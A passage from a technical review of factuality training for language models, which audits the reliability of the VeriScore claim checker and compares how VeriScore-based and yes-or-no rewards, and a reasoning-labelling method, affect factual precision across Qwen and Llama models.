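The same two annotators also checked VeriScore. Without seeing its verdicts, they used web search results to judge 300 claims, 24 of which both considered not to be claims at all. Where they agreed on whether the evidence supported a claim, 97% of the claims VeriScore accepted were supported and 65% of those it rejected were unsupported. VeriScore's acceptances are therefore much more reliable than its rejections.

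This implies that the precision figures are too low. VeriScore accepted about 35% of the untrained model's biography claims. Applying the audit's rates gives a rough estimate of the share that the evidence supports:

$$0.35 \times 0.97 + 0.65 \times 0.35 \approx 0.57$$

On these figures, VeriScore accepts only about 60% of supported claims and about 2% of unsupported ones, so it would register a ten-point improvement as about six points. As a training reward, it would penalize many supported claims but rarely reward an unsupported one. The estimate is uncertain because the audited claims came from both sets of requests and the team had balanced accepted and rejected ones. The annotators also agreed on whether a claim was supported in only 78% of the cases they could compare, and the calculation leaves out those on which they disagreed.

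The choice of evidence mattered even more. When the team checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the evidence supported fewer claims, and precision fell by about twenty percentage points. For the untrained model, it fell from 35.1% to 14.0%.

The order of the methods also changed. With Wikipedia as evidence, FactGRPO had significantly higher precision than the untrained model. But annotators confirmed only 76% of the claims the checker accepted using Wikipedia, compared with 97% of those it accepted using web search.

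Other choices that have nothing to do with training also moved the scores:

- Two runs of VeriScore on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.
- Changing which models were in the comparison changed $K$, which could shift F1 by more than 0.1 for the same answers.
- Switching to a version of the LongFact questions from 2026 instead of 2024 shifted scores by about 19 points for the same model.

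KnowRL's results on short questions show a similar problem. Before KnowRL training, the DeepSeek model's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 78.0% to 62.5% when Ren and colleagues let it choose its words with some randomness and averaged the results of five answers per question. That 15.5-point drop is about three-quarters of the 20.3 points they had attributed to training. With randomness both before and after training, the improvement was 14.2 points.

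A score from one paper therefore can't serve as the baseline for another. Scoring both models in the same session, as the reproduction team did for FactAlign's released model, avoids much of this problem.

### Two rewards in another team's hands

The May 2026 paper *Only Say What You Know* is a second outside test. It trained five models with the VeriScore-based reward of Chen and colleagues and with the yes-or-no reward from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, mainly as baselines for its own method. The table shows average factual precision, in percent, on five sets of requests.

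| Model | No factuality training | VeriScore reward | Yes-or-no reward | The team's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 55.5 | 54.9 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 70.4 |

Neither reward changed precision by more than about 2.5 points on any model. The original papers reported gains of 23 to 24 points with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B.

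With the VeriScore reward, Llama 3.1 8B's combined F1 score rose from 61.5 to 68.0, but nearly all of that gain came from recall, which rose from 67.7 to 80.6. The model wrote more supported claims, and probably more unsupported ones too, because precision hardly changed. Someone who read only the F1 scores could easily make the mistake of thinking the model had become more careful.

The choice of test questions probably doesn't explain the missing gains, since all five sets were among the six that Chen and colleagues had used. But Llama 3.1 8B started at 62.9% here, compared with 45.0% in the original paper, so it had less room to improve. Part of that difference may come from running VeriScore with GPT-5, and part from an extra stage, before training with either reward, that taught the Llama models to reason. A team also has less reason to tune a baseline than its own method.

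That method uses claim checks to label the model's reasoning instead of to reward its answers:

1. The model reasons about a request and writes an answer.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step, and the program marks the step as reliable or unreliable.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, removing or softening whatever depends on unreliable steps, without adding new information.
4. The model learns to write the reasoning, the labels and the revised answer by imitation.

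In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting alone raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. The trained model receives no verdicts from VeriScore when it answers, so it has to label its own reasoning. It may therefore drop a true and important point that it has marked as unreliable. Recall fell on all three Qwen models, from 79.4 to 73.1 on Qwen3-8B, but rose on both Llama models.

Precision rose by 7.5 to 10.6 points across the five models, far more than with either reward. But the team that designed the method also tested it, as in the original FLAME and FactGRPO results, and used VeriScore for both the training labels and the final scores.
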